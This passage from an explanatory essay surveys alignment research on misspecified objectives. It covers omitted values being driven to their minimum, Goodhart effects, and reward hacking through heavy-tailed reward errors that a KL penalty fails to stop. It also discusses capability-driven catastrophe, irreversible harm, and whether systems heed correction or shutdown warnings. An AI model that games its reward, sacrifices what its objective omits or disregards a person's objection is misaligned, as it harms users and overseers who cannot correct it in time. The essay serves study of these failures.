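The paper's remedy is for the robot to assume that she chose her block to signal which shape she wants. Someone who wanted the second shape would have placed her block on top, so a side placement now identifies the first shape. Milli and Dragan found that treating people as teachers can backfire. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that this assumption gives the person more control over the result, even if it describes her less accurately. The argument is strongest in games like this one, where she gives up nothing by signalling.

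### What happens to whatever the objective omits

When correction fails, the robot's estimate decides what happens. Let E(x) be the value the robot assigns to an act x, and let M(x) be the true value minus this estimate, which includes everything the robot gets wrong. Compared with doing nothing, the act changes the person's welfare by

[E(x) − E(nothing)] + [M(x) − M(nothing)]

A robot that maximises E never lowers E. The person ends up worse off only if M falls by more than E rises, so the damage depends on whether the robot can raise E by lowering M.

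*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a person cares about. She always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving the world by that measure until it reaches the highest attainable score or gets as close to it as possible.

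If the process settles down, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could take a little more from that attribute and spend the freed resources on one the objective includes. In the paper's example, the designer of a website that recommends content has a utility equal to the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, which start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. If revenue and engagement rise together, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Someone who checked only while the total was rising would think the objective was working.

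The main theorem concerns how bad the result can get. It says that the person's utility will eventually fall below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. One set of conditions that guarantees this is that

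- utility and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute;
- the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute never rises as the person gets more of it, and shrinks towards zero;
- each extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how far the neglected attribute can fall. Suppose a person's convenience c and privacy p can add up to at most zero, and her utility is −e^(−c) − e^(−p). Both start at zero, which gives her a utility of −2. A robot that maximises only convenience lowers her utility to about −3.1 if privacy can't fall below −1, but to about −22,000 if privacy can fall to −10.

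Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss doesn't occur. If the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, and its objective values the included ones as the person does, any increase in its objective is a real gain for her. Regular correction can also work. The person gives the robot the attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they require, and revises the list as the world changes. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot changes the world slowly enough between revisions and wastes no resources. A robot that could waste resources might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and in the worst case she would have to switch it off immediately.

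Their robot has a fixed objective and doesn't learn. But a learner whose hypothesis class leaves out privacy is in much the same position, because no evidence will make it value privacy for its own sake.

### Familiar tasks and hard optimisation

A false objective can be useful while conditions stay the same. If the document assistant's future tasks resemble its first 20, always picking the slower service protects its user's privacy 80% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random. If the private service later becomes the slower one in only 20% of tasks, the same rule protects her privacy only 20% of the time, and the assistant can't detect the change from the earlier choices.

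Searching harder can break the pattern even if the range of available options doesn't change. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the score that a machine optimises as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error, and examine G among options with ever higher scores. If G and ξ are normally distributed and G varies more than ξ, G keeps rising with the score. If they are independent with variances of 1 and 0.5, an option with a very high score has a true value of about two thirds of that score. The correlation between M and G among the top options still falls to zero, but they call this case benign because G keeps rising.

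In their worst case, the error occasionally takes extreme values, and these tend to occur when G is low. The highest scores then come almost entirely from error, and the average of G falls towards its minimum. The document assistant would face something like this if the slowest services were slow because they copy every file. Perhaps surprisingly, G falls faster in this example when extreme errors are rarer. Doubling the required score cuts the average of G to a quarter for one error distribution, and to a sixteenth for another with fewer extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related results, including a catastrophic case in which the average of the true goal falls without limit.

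The method of optimisation also matters. Developers often penalise the KL divergence between a language model and its starting point to limit how far training can move it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty can fail if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors aren't rare enough. Suppose some answers have a measured reward of a million, all of it error, and the original model gives them one time in a billion. Raising that to one time in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. The paper doesn't claim that training will always find such a policy, and it notes that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

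Another method is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that this avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of reward distributions, because the score grows no faster than a power of log n. That class excludes distributions with the heaviest tails, where the probability of an extreme reward falls only as a power of its size.

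In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the worst outcomes come from competence. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot maximising a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world into something people wouldn't recognise. They define catastrophe as an outcome whose value falls below a threshold set between the value of uninformed behaviour and the much lower value of competently pursuing an unrelated objective.

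Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will provably cause a catastrophe by pursuing almost any fixed objective that concerns only outcomes. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what she wants. But limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. An agent that keeps learning from people doesn't have a fixed objective, so the proof applies most directly after learning has stopped, or to whatever the agent can't learn.

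### Damage that lasts

The time a mistake takes to correct matters most when its effects are reversible. As a rough rule,

total loss = loss per act × number of acts before someone corrects it + whatever nobody can restore

An hour of unwanted noise lowers the utility of the robot's owner by 1. If she complains after three one-hour cleanings and the robot listens, she has lost 3. A scratched floor lowers her utility by 20 the first time it happens, and the robot can't undo the scratch even if it learns instantly from her reaction.

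The rule also shows why correction has to work in practice, not just in the robot's calculations. The person must notice the mistake and have a way to object, and the robot's hypotheses must allow it to take the objection seriously. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person sees the state of the world before each revision, and add that the robot must not interfere with her ability to revise its objective. The document assistant's user can't see the copy of her file, and by the time she finds out about it, someone else might have it.

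### The case for graceful failure

There is good evidence that many wrong models do little damage. Despite their theorem, Marklund and colleagues observe that most published examples of machines exploiting a flawed reward are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. Freedman, Shah and Dragan gave robots in gridworlds the wrong choice sets and found that the median regret was zero, although the worst case was severe.

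The most direct test is in *AssistanceZero*, which built eight models of human players in a Minecraft-like game, trained an assistant with each, and paired every assistant with the other models. Some of the models predicted real players badly. In most pairings, the assistant still reduced the number of actions the player needed without reducing the share of the house they completed. This game has nearly every feature that keeps losses small. The player can see a wrong block, which loses one point, and removing it earns the point back. The assistant also can't gain by sacrificing a value its objective leaves out, because the objective is the finished house.

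The experiments of 2025 and 2026 on these questions use block-building games and simulations, and none tests a highly capable system that has left out something its users care about. The argument for graceful failure in such systems therefore rests largely on how they would respond to a warning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) grants that artificial agents won't always do what people want, but considers it a big step from that to agents so unconcerned with human preferences that they would cause an existential catastrophe after someone had emphatically told them not to.

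An emphatic warning is much stronger evidence than an ordinary objection. Suppose the owner of the old papers shouts at the robot to stop. She would do this 95% of the time if she needed them, but only once in 10,000 times if she didn't. Even a robot that started with a 0.1% probability that she needs the papers would raise it to about 90% and stop. A robot without that hypothesis would still throw out the papers, since it would attribute the shout to a very rare mistake. To stop, it would need at least a catch-all hypothesis that she has some reason it can't represent, and it would have to treat going ahead as harmful if that hypothesis is true.
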